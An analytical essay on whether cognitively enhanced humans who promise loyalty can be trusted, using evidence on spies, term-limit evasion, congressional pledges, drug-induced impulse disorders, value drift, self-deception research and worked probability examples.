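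The real number must be higher, because no database includes uncaught spies, and the government keeps some known cases secret. In every decade from 1950 to 1990, more Americans began spying than the authorities arrested, so at any given time some were still undiscovered. But even if there were ten times as many spies in 1985 as anyone has discovered, they would still have been fewer than one in 10,000.

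Spies are also hard to pick out because they are rare. Four-fifths of the first 150 spies had at least one of the problems that vetting looks for, such as debts, heavy drinking or a criminal record. Many people who never betray anyone have the same problems, and Herbig and Wiskoff accept that these alone can't predict spying.

Millions of cleared people accepted a duty, had the means to violate it, and apparently didn't, which is the most reassuring record available to the panel. Some of the credit may belong to the vetting, which kept out worse risks, but most presumably belongs to ordinary decency and the fear of prison.

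It is less clear how many of them were ever tempted. Spying usually paid badly. Of the 50 people who began in 1990 or later and whose pay Herbig could establish, 34 received nothing. Nearly all of the 67 went to prison. A clerk with a clearance would also have to find a foreign buyer and live with constant fear. Most clearance holders probably never found betrayal attractive, so they had little occasion to show the kind of loyalty the panel needs.

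### Presidents at the end of their terms

Presidents who reach a term limit have to give up an office they very much wanted. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced what 234 presidents in 106 countries did from 2000 onward. About a third of those who reached the end of their terms made a serious attempt to stay, and two-thirds of those attempts succeeded, according to an article by the researchers that Democracy Digest quotes in *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*. So roughly two in nine of the presidents who had to leave stayed in office.

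Versteeg told the University of Virginia School of Law that none of these leaders simply ignored the constitution. Most tried to amend it. Vladimir Putin spent four years as prime minister while an ally held the presidency, then became president again. About 15% of the attempts relied on judges to reinterpret the limit or strike it down, according to *The new authoritarianism* (2020), the researchers' article reposted by Hot Air. Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua argued that term limits violated his human rights, and the court agreed.

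A president who stays on in this way can say he has respected the law throughout, and may well believe it. The words "against you" in the candidate's promise are just as open to interpretation. If she can influence whoever interprets them, she may never have to break the promise openly.

Courts mostly approved what the president wanted. An important exception was Colombia, whose Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from extending his time in office a second time. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that broad popular resistance may work better than courts. If that is right, the panel should not rely on a small oversight board, which an enhanced person might persuade or help to appoint. But popular resistance depends on many people noticing what is happening while they can still stop it.

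The study may make some presidents look worse than they were and others better. Some never personally promised to leave and only took office under a rule someone else had written. Some had the support of most voters, and it is debatable whether a popular president who lawfully changes a rule has betrayed anyone. But some of those who left quietly may have done so only because they expected to lose, in which case their departure would be better evidence of their opponents' strength than of their own loyalty.

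### Members of Congress who promised to leave

Some American politicians came closer to the candidate's situation, because they made a personal promise that nobody could enforce. Term limits were a popular cause in the 1994 elections, and many candidates pledged to limit their own service. The Supreme Court struck down state laws limiting congressional terms in 1995, and Congress failed to pass a constitutional amendment, so the pledges had no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Term Limits for Members of Congress* (2000) counts 59 members with such a pledge in the 1999–2000 Congress.

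The first large test came in 2000. Ten House members had promised in 1994 to serve only three two-year terms, and CBS News reported that seven were retiring as promised while three were running again. Matt Salmon of Arizona, one of the seven, said, "It's important to do it because I said I'd do it." Helen Chenoweth of Idaho also left on time, which Reason's *Putting Politics Before Principle* treats, with some irony, as strange behavior for a politician.

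PR Watch's *Remember Those Term-Limit Pledges?* found that slightly more than half of the members of Congress who had made term-limit pledges kept them in the ten years after 1994. But all ten members of the next large group, who were due to leave in 2006, ran again. Seven had promised to leave after twelve years and three after six. One of the three was Timothy Johnson of Illinois, who had warned in his first campaign that people who stay too long in Washington lose touch.

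The difference has several possible explanations, and twenty people are too few to decide between them. People have longer to change their minds in twelve years than in six. Term limits had also faded as an issue, so breaking the pledge had milder consequences. And the seven who had served twelve years were the ones who had kept wanting the job and winning it. Colleagues who had made the same promise but lost an election or tired of Washington had already left, so they never had to choose whether to keep it. The panel could face a similar problem, since the enhanced people who still hold power after many years may be those who most wanted to keep it.

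Some of the pledges were surely insincere, and a perfect detector would have exposed them. George Nethercutt of Washington State made his while running against the Speaker of the House, Tom Foley, who had served for 30 years. According to Salon's *Broken contract* (1999), a group that favored term limits spent $320,000 on advertisements against Foley. Nethercutt had an obvious reason to make the pledge whether or not he meant it. But after he won, he argued on the House floor for a constitutional amendment to limit everyone's terms, so he may have believed in the cause. He still ran for and won a fourth term in 2000.

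Someone can think that every member should leave after six years and still object to leaving alone, because a district that keeps sending newcomers will have less influence than its neighbors. Scott McInnis of Colorado gave up his own pledge to leave in 1998 for roughly this reason. His press secretary told Time that McInnis had gone through "a bit of a learning curve" and learned how much a small state depends on seniority. Staying also got him a seat on the powerful committee that writes tax law.

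McInnis could have learned about seniority from any textbook before he made the promise, but he apparently found it a persuasive reason only once he had it himself. An enhanced person could probably find such reasons more easily than he did.

The voters he had made the promise to had a chance to release him from it, and arguably did when 70% of them re-elected him. The candidate could be given a similar way out that requires her to ask before setting her promise aside, but this works only as long as she would accept a refusal.

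### Promises that politicians do keep

Many political parties are highly likely to keep their election promises once they enter government, so it would be wrong to conclude that people in power generally break their promises. Robert Thomson and colleagues (2017) found this in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, after checking more than 20,000 promises from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They also found that parties that govern alone keep more of their promises than parties in coalitions.

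So power can also make people more reliable. It does so here because the parties had mostly promised things they wanted to do, such as cutting a tax or building a railway, and power removed the obstacles. They also had to face the voters again. But power makes a promise to leave office easier to break and gives the leader more to lose by keeping it.

The candidate may well make both kinds of promise. If she promises to work on making AI safe, and she wants to, more ability should help her do it. Her promise never to use that ability against anyone is more like a leader's promise to respect a term limit. The panel should be careful not to treat years of keeping the first promise as strong evidence that she will keep the second.

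### Whether betrayal would stay rare

Perhaps one in 100,000 people with access to secrets was a known spy, while one in three presidents tried to stay past a term limit. Power may not explain the whole difference, because presidents differ from clearance holders in other ways. They had spent their lives seeking office, they could often stay by lawful means, and most would not have gone to prison for trying. No study has taken people of similar character and given some of them a president's opportunities.

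Choosing people who do not want power might not help the panel do better than the voters did, because anyone who applies for enhancement wants something from it. Politicians who pledged to limit their terms also seemed to distrust long careers in power, yet nearly half of those who reached their limit in the first ten years stayed on.

At a rate of one betrayal in 100,000, a program could enhance a thousand people with only about a 1% risk that any of them would turn. At one in three, a program with just two people would more likely than not include someone who did, if each decided independently. These records don't show where between those rates an enhanced person would fall. They do give reason to expect that the risk rises as the gains from betrayal grow and the chance of punishment shrinks, and enhancement could change both.

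Herbig and Wiskoff complain that the security system persistently favors assessing the person over the position. Some jobs offer far more opportunity for spying than others, whoever holds them. After a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow gave secrets to the Soviets, the Marine Corps stopped sending inexperienced guards to posts in the Eastern Bloc. A panel with a perfect lie detector would be especially likely to concentrate on the person, because that is what the detector can examine. The panel could also ask how much any one enhanced person could do alone, and try to limit that enough for the low rate of spying among clearance holders to be a fair comparison.

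## When the enhancement changes the person

The Americans who turned to spying after the government cleared them still had the minds that investigators had vetted, but an enhanced person will not. The purpose of the procedure is to change how she thinks, and it could also change what she cares about, either at once or through gradual value drift. The panel would then be relying on a promise that was sincere when she made it, even though she no longer wants the same things.

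### When to test

If the panel tests an adult before enhancement, it can still turn her away, but she can only guess what she will value after the enhancement changes her. If the panel waits until afterward, her answers will describe the person she has become, but she may already have the new abilities, and failing the test will not remove them.

If the treatment worked in stages, the panel could test the candidate before each stage and stop at the first bad answer. Each promise would then have to hold through only a small change. This is a good reason to raise intelligence slowly, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. But small changes are easy to miss. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the candidate's concern for other people's safety falls by 2% a month. Each month she notices no difference from the month before and sincerely says that she hasn't changed. After three years she has lost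 more than half of her concern. The panel would do better to ask what she would do in particular situations and compare her answers with the ones she gave at the beginning.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen lists two obvious drawbacks of working on the genes of future children: the baby has to grow up, and it can't consent. A person enhanced this way has no earlier self whose values could drift. Her values will form as anyone's do, from temperament and upbringing, except that she may be cleverer than the people raising her. She will already be enhanced by the time a panel can question her, so the panel could decide what work to offer her, but not whether to enhance her.

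The methods that allow an early test also seem to be the weaker ones. Benson-Tilsen's goal is people seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. His optimistic estimate is that gene editing in adults could add at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active, the best periods for learning have passed, and many cells would not receive the edits. An adult who started four standard deviations above average might reach seven, but only about one person in 30,000 starts that high.

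### What the procedure might do to the brain

Benson-Tilsen thinks value drift is a much greater danger with brain emulation (scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer) than with methods that modify a living brain. The structures beneath the cortex are especially important for values, and they are more varied than the cortex, so they would be harder to model accurately. Engineers would probably fill the gaps with whatever made the simulation run well, but it could run well and still not share the scanned person's values.

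A living brain already has working versions of these structures, so there is less to get wrong. There is still some reason for caution, which Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law. If a simple change could have made our ancestors more intelligent but did not evolve, it probably had some disadvantage that outweighed the benefit. That disadvantage may no longer matter. For example, a brain that needs more energy was a serious problem when food was scarce but is barely one now. But the disadvantage could also be a change in temperament. If a treatment made people cleverer but slightly less attached to others, an intelligence test would detect only the first effect.

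### Patients who began to gamble

A medical treatment can unintentionally change what people pursue. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Dopamine is also important in the brain's response to rewards, and some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these behaviors impulse control disorders.

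Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years and interviewed them annually. Of the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The figure was 52% among patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12% among those who never had. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with a higher risk. Only 55 patients had never taken the drugs, so the true figure for that group could plausibly be from 5% to 30%.

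Surveys of patients at a single time give lower rates, because many episodes begin and end within five years. The largest, of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, found one of four disorders in 17% of those taking dopamine agonists and about 7% of the rest. A manufacturer supported that study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, but *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found a similar difference in Luxembourg, 15.4% against 6.9%. Pathological gambling alone is much rarer. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* gives rates of 1.7% to 6.1% in Parkinson's disease, compared with 0.9% to 2.5% over a lifetime in the general public.

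These patients did not seem likely to become gamblers. According to the same review, doctors generally describe people with Parkinson's as industrious, cautious and rigid, with little interest in novelty. If one of them had promised before treatment never to gamble away her savings, she would have meant it. A perfect lie detector would have passed her, and so would a panel that looked only at her past behavior. Some warning signs exist, including a personal or family history of drug or alcohol abuse and a relatively impulsive personality, but they only raise or lower the odds.

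Doctors choose who gets the drugs, so the patients who take them may differ in other ways from those who don't. The disease itself might also contribute. Doctors prescribe the same drugs for pituitary tumors, which provides a partial check. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of these patients and found that the odds of an impulse control disorder were 2.4 times as high among those who took the drugs as among people who did not. So the effect probably doesn't depend on having Parkinson's. However, the increase in gambling could have been due to chance, and every study had a serious risk of bias. The questionnaires can also be very sensitive, and one identified a disorder in 42% of an untreated comparison group.

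The precedent is also weaker because an impulse control disorder is a failure to resist an urge. A patient who gambles may hate doing it, and the drug may have left her considered values unchanged but made her worse at acting on them. The result would be much the same for the panel, but such a patient might welcome help, whereas someone whose values had changed would see nothing to fix.

Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drugs. A panel would have the same safeguard if enhancement came as a daily pill, because it could stop the pill. It could not easily reverse gene edits or remove transplanted brain tissue, and it could not erase what an enhanced person had already learned.

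Patients also rarely mention the problem unless someone asks, and doctors did not recognize the link until several years after the newer drugs came into use, according to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* (2026). A lie detector would help with patients too embarrassed to admit what they are doing, as long as the doctor knew what to ask. With enhancement, nobody will know at first which changes to ask about.

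### New company, or none

A procedure that didn't directly change the candidate's values could still change them by changing her life. She may no longer care most about impressing the people she made her promise to. If few others can follow her reasoning, she may stop explaining it.

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, suspects that something like this already happens to some very gifted children, though only some. With too few peers, they become drawn to ambitious projects they can carry out alone and without anyone's permission. He calls this quite speculative and thinks it is mostly harmless. It would be more harmful in someone who had promised to leave important decisions to other people. He hopes that if there were many more such children, they could spend time together and would be more inclined to work with the rest of humanity.

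Society would also have less influence over unusual minds, as Benson-Tilsen explains in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. People instill values in each other, notice when someone is lying or overconfident, and punish bad behavior, but they have learned to do this with people of ordinary abilities and may do it badly with anyone far outside that range. Enhanced people might well become selfish or reckless if the public came to fear and persecute them. They might also become overconfident because they were the cleverest people around, and trust their own judgment about when it was acceptable to break a rule.

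*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* recommends enhancing people in groups, partly because loneliness might lead a single enhanced person in some strange direction. But Benson-Tilsen worries that a close group of enhanced people would make the same mistakes together and check each other less. Both could be right, since a group protects the panel from one member's peculiarities but not from an idea that all its members find convincing. It would probably help if the members had different backgrounds and kept close friends outside the group.

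The number of enhanced people matters too. Benson-Tilsen argues that if only a few people have access to a powerful technology, they may depart from the moral standards of everyone else, who will be less able to restrain them. Wide access would strengthen the majority as well. A panel that selects a few trustworthy candidates therefore creates the small, separate group he worries about, although it may also keep out some people who should not have these abilities.

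### Being persuaded

The candidate might also change her values because she meets an argument that seems to require it. Philosophers have already produced arguments that would drastically affect anyone who fully accepted them. An evolutionary debunking argument, for example, says that natural selection gave people their moral convictions because those convictions helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. It concludes that we have no good reason to trust our moral convictions. Dale and Saad suggest in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that an AI system that abandoned its original values in response to such an argument would probably be vulnerable to other revisionary arguments too.

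Most people who hear a debunking argument go on treating their friends as they did before. They may suspect a mistake they can't find, or not care enough about philosophy to act on the argument. An enhanced person might follow arguments further and be more willing to act on her conclusions, but she might also be better at finding the mistake.

A kind person can reach alarming conclusions from kindness alone. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that someone who wants to do good in general, but has no particular commitment to the people who already exist, could easily come to believe some form of utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total well-being. She might then decide that other beings would make better use of the resources that keep existing people alive. The post's author replies that a kind person would hardly kill anyone for that reason. This seems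 right about most kind people, but it may not hold for someone with an unusually powerful mind who has thought about the question for decades with nobody able to argue back.

Some changes of this kind are improvements. Many people who once defended slavery were argued out of it, and we would not want to have bound them to their earlier views. Some of the candidate's present values are probably mistaken too, so the panel can't simply ask her to keep them all. It has a better case for asking her to keep one commitment, that she won't impose her conclusions on people who reject them, however good her reasons seem.

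### Choosing what one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't rationally make certain choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would value most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that the experiences Paul has in mind teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and change their core preferences and goals.

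Tasting a durian for the first time teaches a woman what it tastes like but doesn't change what she cares about. Other people can tell her that the fruit smells like dead rats and that everyone either loves or hates it, but, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts Paul's point, this does not tell her what it will taste like to her or how she will value it. Having a first child may both teach her what an experience is like and change what she cares about. Before the birth she can't know what it is like to love that child, so she can't work out how much she would value being a parent. She also can't safely rely on her present preferences, because becoming a parent may replace them. If she now cares most about her career and would later care most about her child, it is unclear which preferences should decide whether she has one.

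Enhancement could easily be an experience of this kind. The candidate has never seen the best living scientists struggle to follow her reasoning, and reading about such a life might tell her as little as reading about durian tells someone who has never tasted it. Projection bias makes people underestimate changes they know are coming, such as getting hungry. If Paul is right, the candidate may be unable to picture the new situation well enough to make even a biased estimate.

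A common objection is that people can choose sensibly without imagining the outcome. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone who is uncertain about her future preferences can estimate how likely she is to end up with each set of them and weigh the outcomes accordingly. A woman deciding whether to have a child could learn a good deal from how other people like her felt about it afterward. Paul replies that choosing this way means ignoring one's own perspective on one's life. That may be a loss for the woman, but the panel wants an accurate forecast of the candidate's conduct, and statistics would serve that purpose very well.

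The objection is much stronger for the thousandth enhanced person than for the first. If 950 of the previous 999 had kept their promises, the next candidate and the panel would both know roughly what to expect. The earliest candidates have nobody to learn from, and they may also face the fewest equals.

Imagination might improve with practice, too. *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* criticizes Paul for defining these experiences so strictly that she reaches a strong conclusion but misses more interesting questions about how people can learn to imagine their future selves. The candidate could spend time in positions of authority, or among people she can easily outthink, before she promises anything. She would still be guessing about enhancement, but with some relevant experience to base the guess on.

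### The nobleman and his wife

Parfit's young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

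Suppose that in middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Normally a person who has received a promise can release the one who made it. But his wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man has no right to release her from it.

The nobleman is a better model for the candidate than someone who insists that she will never change. He is sincere about his ideals but realistic about whether they will last, and he gives his wife a veto that does not depend on his later goodwill, because the law will support her. But an enhanced person might persuade her guardian to consent, or find a way to get what she wants without the guardian's signature.

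The main objection is that the young man may be wrong. By middle age he will know more about farming, peasants and his own family, and may have good reasons to change his mind. Christine Korsgaard makes a related criticism in *Self-Constitution* (2009). If he really thinks there are good reasons to give the land away, he should expect to be able to act on them later, but he treats his older self as an opponent to outmaneuver. This seems a little unfair to him, since people do lose ideals for bad reasons, and wealth is a common one. But the objection does show that precommitment is risky, because if the candidate binds herself and later discovers that the panel is making a terrible mistake, she will be unable to stop it.

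How much she should bind herself depends on what can go wrong. A permanent promise to follow the panel's scientific opinions would be foolish, because she will probably learn that some are false. A veto over irreversible actions is easier to defend, because wrongly delaying such an action will often do less harm than wrongly allowing it.

Parfit's story also gives an enhanced person an excuse for breaking a promise. If the nobleman ceases to exist when he loses his ideals, a woman whose mind has changed enormously could say that somebody else made her promise. Parfit himself suggests that a commitment may have less force when the person who made it has changed a great deal. The panel might prefer candidates who believe that a promise still binds them after they have changed, but that belief could change too.

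### Does intelligence protect against self-deception?

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares hope for the opposite change, that enhanced people will learn to catch themselves rationalizing. If that ability extended to their own motives, enhancement could make an honest promise more reliable, because the person would notice when she was inventing reasons to break it. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* also argues that values become more stable as people get better at understanding themselves, and that intelligence helps with this. Its author admits to having no tools for the problems that are hardest to predict.

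Benson-Tilsen takes a middle position. Very intelligent people can warp their own thinking, he says, but self-deception has limits. People easily persuade themselves not to worry about something abstract and far away, but almost nobody jumps off a roof sincerely believing he can fly. Knowledge can make a distant danger feel close, as when someone who understands infection sees a used needle. This is plausible, and it suggests that an enhanced person would be harder to fool about physical dangers. But her motives are more like the abstract cases, because she could be wrong for years about why she wants control without anything forcing her to notice.

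The evidence from ordinary people is not very encouraging. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, the tendency to think that other people are more biased than oneself. They described common errors of judgment to students and other adults, who rated how prone they and other people were to each error. Most saw more bias in others. People who did better on measures of cognitive ability did not have smaller blind spots, and if anything theirs were slightly larger. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

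An intelligent person who says she is less biased than average may be right. Stanovich later accepted that this is often true, because intelligence protects people somewhat against many of the classic errors. He thinks the exception is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favor of what one already believes, which has very little to do with intelligence. Clever people get used to being less biased than others and fail to notice the one area where they are not. This is a problem for the panel, because people have a side on the question of whether they deserve to be trusted with power.

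Dan Kahan and colleagues went further in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), which reports an experiment on 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw these results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have done harm, since 75% of the people who used it improved (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who did not (107 of 128). It looks effective if you consider only the largest number, 223. Most participants got this wrong, and people who were good with numbers did better. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as changes in crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. In some versions, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

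When the table was about guns, people were more likely to get the right answer if it suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among people who were poor with numbers and about 45 among those who were good with them. Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people accepted the obvious answer when they liked it and did the harder calculation when they didn't. If the candidate reasons like this, she will examine every argument for restraint carefully and accept arguments for taking control with little scrutiny.

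Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017) found that people interpreted the data in line with their politics, but that more numerate people were no more biased than others. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. So the claim that better reasoners are more biased is doubtful. But the failed replications do not show that ability removes the bias, as it would have to for the panel to rely on enhancement to make people honest with themselves.

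Ballarini and Sloman also reported a more hopeful result. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before choosing one, numerate participants were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. Intelligence may help people recognize a good argument against their own side when someone presents it, even if it doesn't help them look for one. An enhanced person would then need critics who could still produce arguments worth her attention.

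All of this evidence comes from the ordinary range of ability. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about people beyond Einstein, and self-knowledge might improve sharply at some level that no study has reached. The existing research suggests that intelligence alone will do little about this kind of bias, but we should not be very confident in that guess, because the enhanced people could be unlike anyone in the studies.

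### Whether enhanced people pose an alignment problem

Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced humans pose no major alignment problem, because they would keep ordinary human emotions and remain understandable to other people, while an AI could have drives that nobody understands. This argument is convincing as a comparison with AI, but weaker as evidence that the enhanced people would be loyal, because tyrants have ordinary human emotions too.

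Benson-Tilsen's list of risks in *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes a more general worry, that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. He wrote the list to collect every serious argument against enhancement he could think of. He says he does not believe many of the items as he presents them, though some give him real pause, and he still supports the project.

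Critics on internet forums are often more worried than he is. One commenter on his post says that millions of people probably have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, and infers that intelligence brings little judgment about what matters. Perhaps many of them have considered the risk and disagree about it. A commenter on a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, fears creating highly intelligent but destructive people, and proposes offering free cognitive enhancement only to those who also accept moral enhancement. The commenter concedes that it is hard to say who would define moral improvement. Nobody has a reliable way to produce it either, and deliberately changing someone's character would make her earlier promises an even poorer guide to her behavior.

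Some people on LessWrong think that enhanced humans would be worse than AI, because nearly everyone has some capacity for cruelty and some wish for power, and an enhanced person could act on both. Others reply that people don't seem to become more sadistic as they get smarter and have more options. This fits common experience, but cruelty is only part of the danger, because someone can take control of other people's lives without wishing to hurt them.

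The argument that enhanced people would remain much like the rest of us is strongest for small gains, which might not be enough to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the enhancement they propose as modest, and compared with a superintelligence it would be. But they also want people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann, who were themselves extraordinary.

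## How much a passed test should count, and what would tell more

A candidate who passes the perfect lie detector could still be wrong about her motives, lose her resolve, or change as her brain changes. The panel needs to know how much the result should raise its confidence in her, and whether other evidence would raise it further. No existing data can settle this, but an example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on.

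### What the test adds

Suppose 100 people ask to be enhanced, and all promise never to use their intelligence against anyone. Ten plan to break the promise. Each of the other 90 will be loyal if she is right about her motives, her intention lasts, and she resists temptations she has never faced, including any that the enhancement creates. Assume each of these three conditions has a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier ones hold.

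Of the 90, 81 are right about their motives. About 73 of those also keep their intention, and about 66 of those also resist the new temptations. So before the test, the chance that a randomly chosen candidate will be loyal is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

The test removes the ten liars, and the chance for a randomly chosen candidate who passes is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

The gain is about seven percentage points. If 50 of the 100 were liars, the same test would double the chance of loyalty.

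| Liars among 100 candidates | Chance of loyalty before the test | Chance after it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.729 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 0.365 | 0.729 | 0.364 |
| 90 | 0.073 | 0.729 | 0.656 |

The test is therefore worth most where infiltrators are common, as they might be in a program that several hostile governments were targeting. It might add almost nothing in a program that chose only among people who had worked together for decades. The panel can't judge the test's value from the number of liars it catches, because few liars will apply if everyone knows about the detector. More might apply if the panel stopped using it.

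However many liars apply, the chance of loyalty after the test is 0.729, because the detector does not change the other three probabilities. The remaining risk of 27% is not far below the share of term-limited presidents who tried to stay in office, and is tens of thousands of times the known rate of spying among people with access to secrets. That risk depends heavily on the invented value of 0.9 for each of the three probabilities. A perfect lie detector is most useful to a panel that already has good reasons to trust sincere people. If each of the three probabilities were 0.99 and ten candidates were liars, the test would cut the risk of betrayal from 12.7% to 3%. If each were 0.8, the test would cut the risk only from 54% to 49%.

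### Several people at once

A program would probably enhance more than one person. If it enhances five who have passed the test, and any one of them could do terrible harm alone, all five must stay loyal. If each has a 0.729 chance of staying loyal and their failures are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.729⁵, or about 0.206.

The five people's loyalties may not be independent. They would have had the same treatment and might spend most of their time together, so whatever corrupted one could corrupt the rest. In the extreme case, where either all five stay loyal or none do, the chance that all stay loyal is 0.729. In a milder case, each person's motives and intentions fail separately, but the treatment leaves either all five able to resist temptation or none of them. The chance that all five stay loyal is then 0.9 × 0.81⁵, or about 0.31.

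Correlated failures make it more likely that nobody turns, but also that everybody does. If failures were independent, all five people would turn in about one in 700 programs. If failures always happened together, all five would turn in 27% of programs. Which matters more to the panel depends on whether loyal members can stop a disloyal one. If three loyal members out of five are enough to do that, the chance of having them is 87% with independent failures and only 73% with failures that always happen together. If the panel relies on enhanced people to watch each other, this is another reason to choose people with different backgrounds, and perhaps to give them different treatments.

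### Turning correlations into success rates

The 0.9 for a lasting intention was a guess. Research on the gap between intentions and behavior provides correlations instead: 0.60 for people whose intentions to exercise were stable and 0.27 for people whose intentions were not. The binomial effect size display converts a correlation into something like a success rate. It compares two equal groups, in this case people with stronger and weaker intentions:

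success rate of the stronger group = 0.50 + r/2

success rate of the weaker group = 0.50 − r/2

When intentions are stable, 80% of the people with stronger intentions succeed, compared with 20% of the others. When intentions are unstable, the figures are 63.5% and 36.5%.

The binomial effect size display assumes that half the people have the stronger intention and that half of all the people do what they intended. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, recommend it for audiences who find correlations hard to interpret, but they discuss critics who think readers will mistake the artificial percentages for real ones.

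That mistake would be serious here, because there is no reason to think that half of all candidates will be loyal. Suppose that 90% keep their promise and that half have the stronger intention. A correlation of 0.27 would then mean that about 98% of those with the stronger intention keep the promise, compared with 82% of the rest. A correlation of 0.60 would be impossible, because even if everyone with the stronger intention kept the promise, the correlation would be only 0.33.

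Intentions and exercise are matters of degree, but the binomial display treats them as things people either have or don't. *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)* describes another conversion, for two continuous measures, which gives the chance that someone above average on one is also above average on the other. It converts a correlation of 0.40 to 63.1%, while the binomial display gives 70%. It converts correlations of 0.60 and 0.27 to about 70% and 59%.

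The research on exercise therefore does not justify replacing the 0.9 in the panel's calculation with 0.8. The panel can still conclude that a stable intention is considerably better evidence than an unstable one, since that is true under either conversion.

### Why sincerity cannot rank the finalists

Ninety people have passed, and the panel has perhaps five places. The detector gave all 90 the same result, so it can't predict any difference between them, just as an entrance exam can't show which applicants will do best at university if they all get full marks.

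Evidence helps the panel choose only if loyal people are more likely to produce it than disloyal people are. All 90 sincerely expect to be loyal, but about 24 will not be. Testing them again with the same question would leave the odds at 66 to 24. Preferring those who seem most certain could favor the self-deceived.

The detector could still help to rank candidates if the panel asked questions that sincere people answer differently.

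### Asking about the past, and about doubts

The candidate may be wrong about whether she will keep a promise, but she is more likely to be right about things she has already done. The panel could ask whether she has ever read a colleague's messages because she had access, when she last gave up authority before she had to, and what she did the last time a promise became hard to keep. It could also ask in what circumstances she would break her current promise, and which of her former colleagues would be most worried to hear that she had been chosen.

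These questions mainly test whether she is right about her motives. If someone says she has no interest in being in charge but truthfully describes taking over three committees, she has given the panel a reason to doubt that claim, perhaps without noticing it. The panel may also learn something from her answers about how she handles temptation, if she has faced much of it.

Some evidence suggests that people neglect their own past performance when predicting how they will do. Dunning describes research in which students predicting their own exam results gave too much weight to the score they were aiming for. When they predicted someone else's result, they rightly relied more on that person's past achievement. An anonymous classmate who knew only a student's previous score predicted the next one better than the student did. A promise of loyalty is much like the score a student is aiming for,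 so the panel should probably give more weight to what the candidate has done than to what the candidate promises.

The detector can't correct her memory. If she has forgotten pushing a colleague aside, or remembers it as a favor to him, she will pass while giving a false account. Specific questions reduce this problem because the panel can check her answers against documents and other people's recollections. A clean record may also mean only that she was never tempted.

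If the panel rejects every candidate who admits a lapse, the people left will be those with unusually clean records and those who remember their own conduct too favorably. It would be better to decide in advance which lapses disqualify someone, and to treat admitting ordinary ones as evidence of self-knowledge.

### Repeating the test

Asking the same person several times tests whether her intention lasts. Each year, the panel could ask her for the smallest emergency in which she would take control without permission. In the first year she might say there is none, in the second she might mention an imminent nuclear war, and in the third a disastrous decision about AI. Asking "Do you still intend to keep your promise?" might not reveal this change, because she could sincerely say yes every time, based on how she then understood the promise.

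Asking about regret before intention might also help. Conner and Norman report that asking people how much they would regret not acting made their intentions better predictors of whether they used a sports center or attended cervical screening. The effect appeared only when the regret question came first, apparently because people then had to take the regret into account in forming the intention. Nobody has tried this with loyalty, though it would take no extra effort.

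Repeated tests before enhancement can exclude people whose resolve wavers in ordinary life, but not someone whose resolve will weaken once she is powerful. Only tests after enhancement could detect that change, and by then she would already hold the power.

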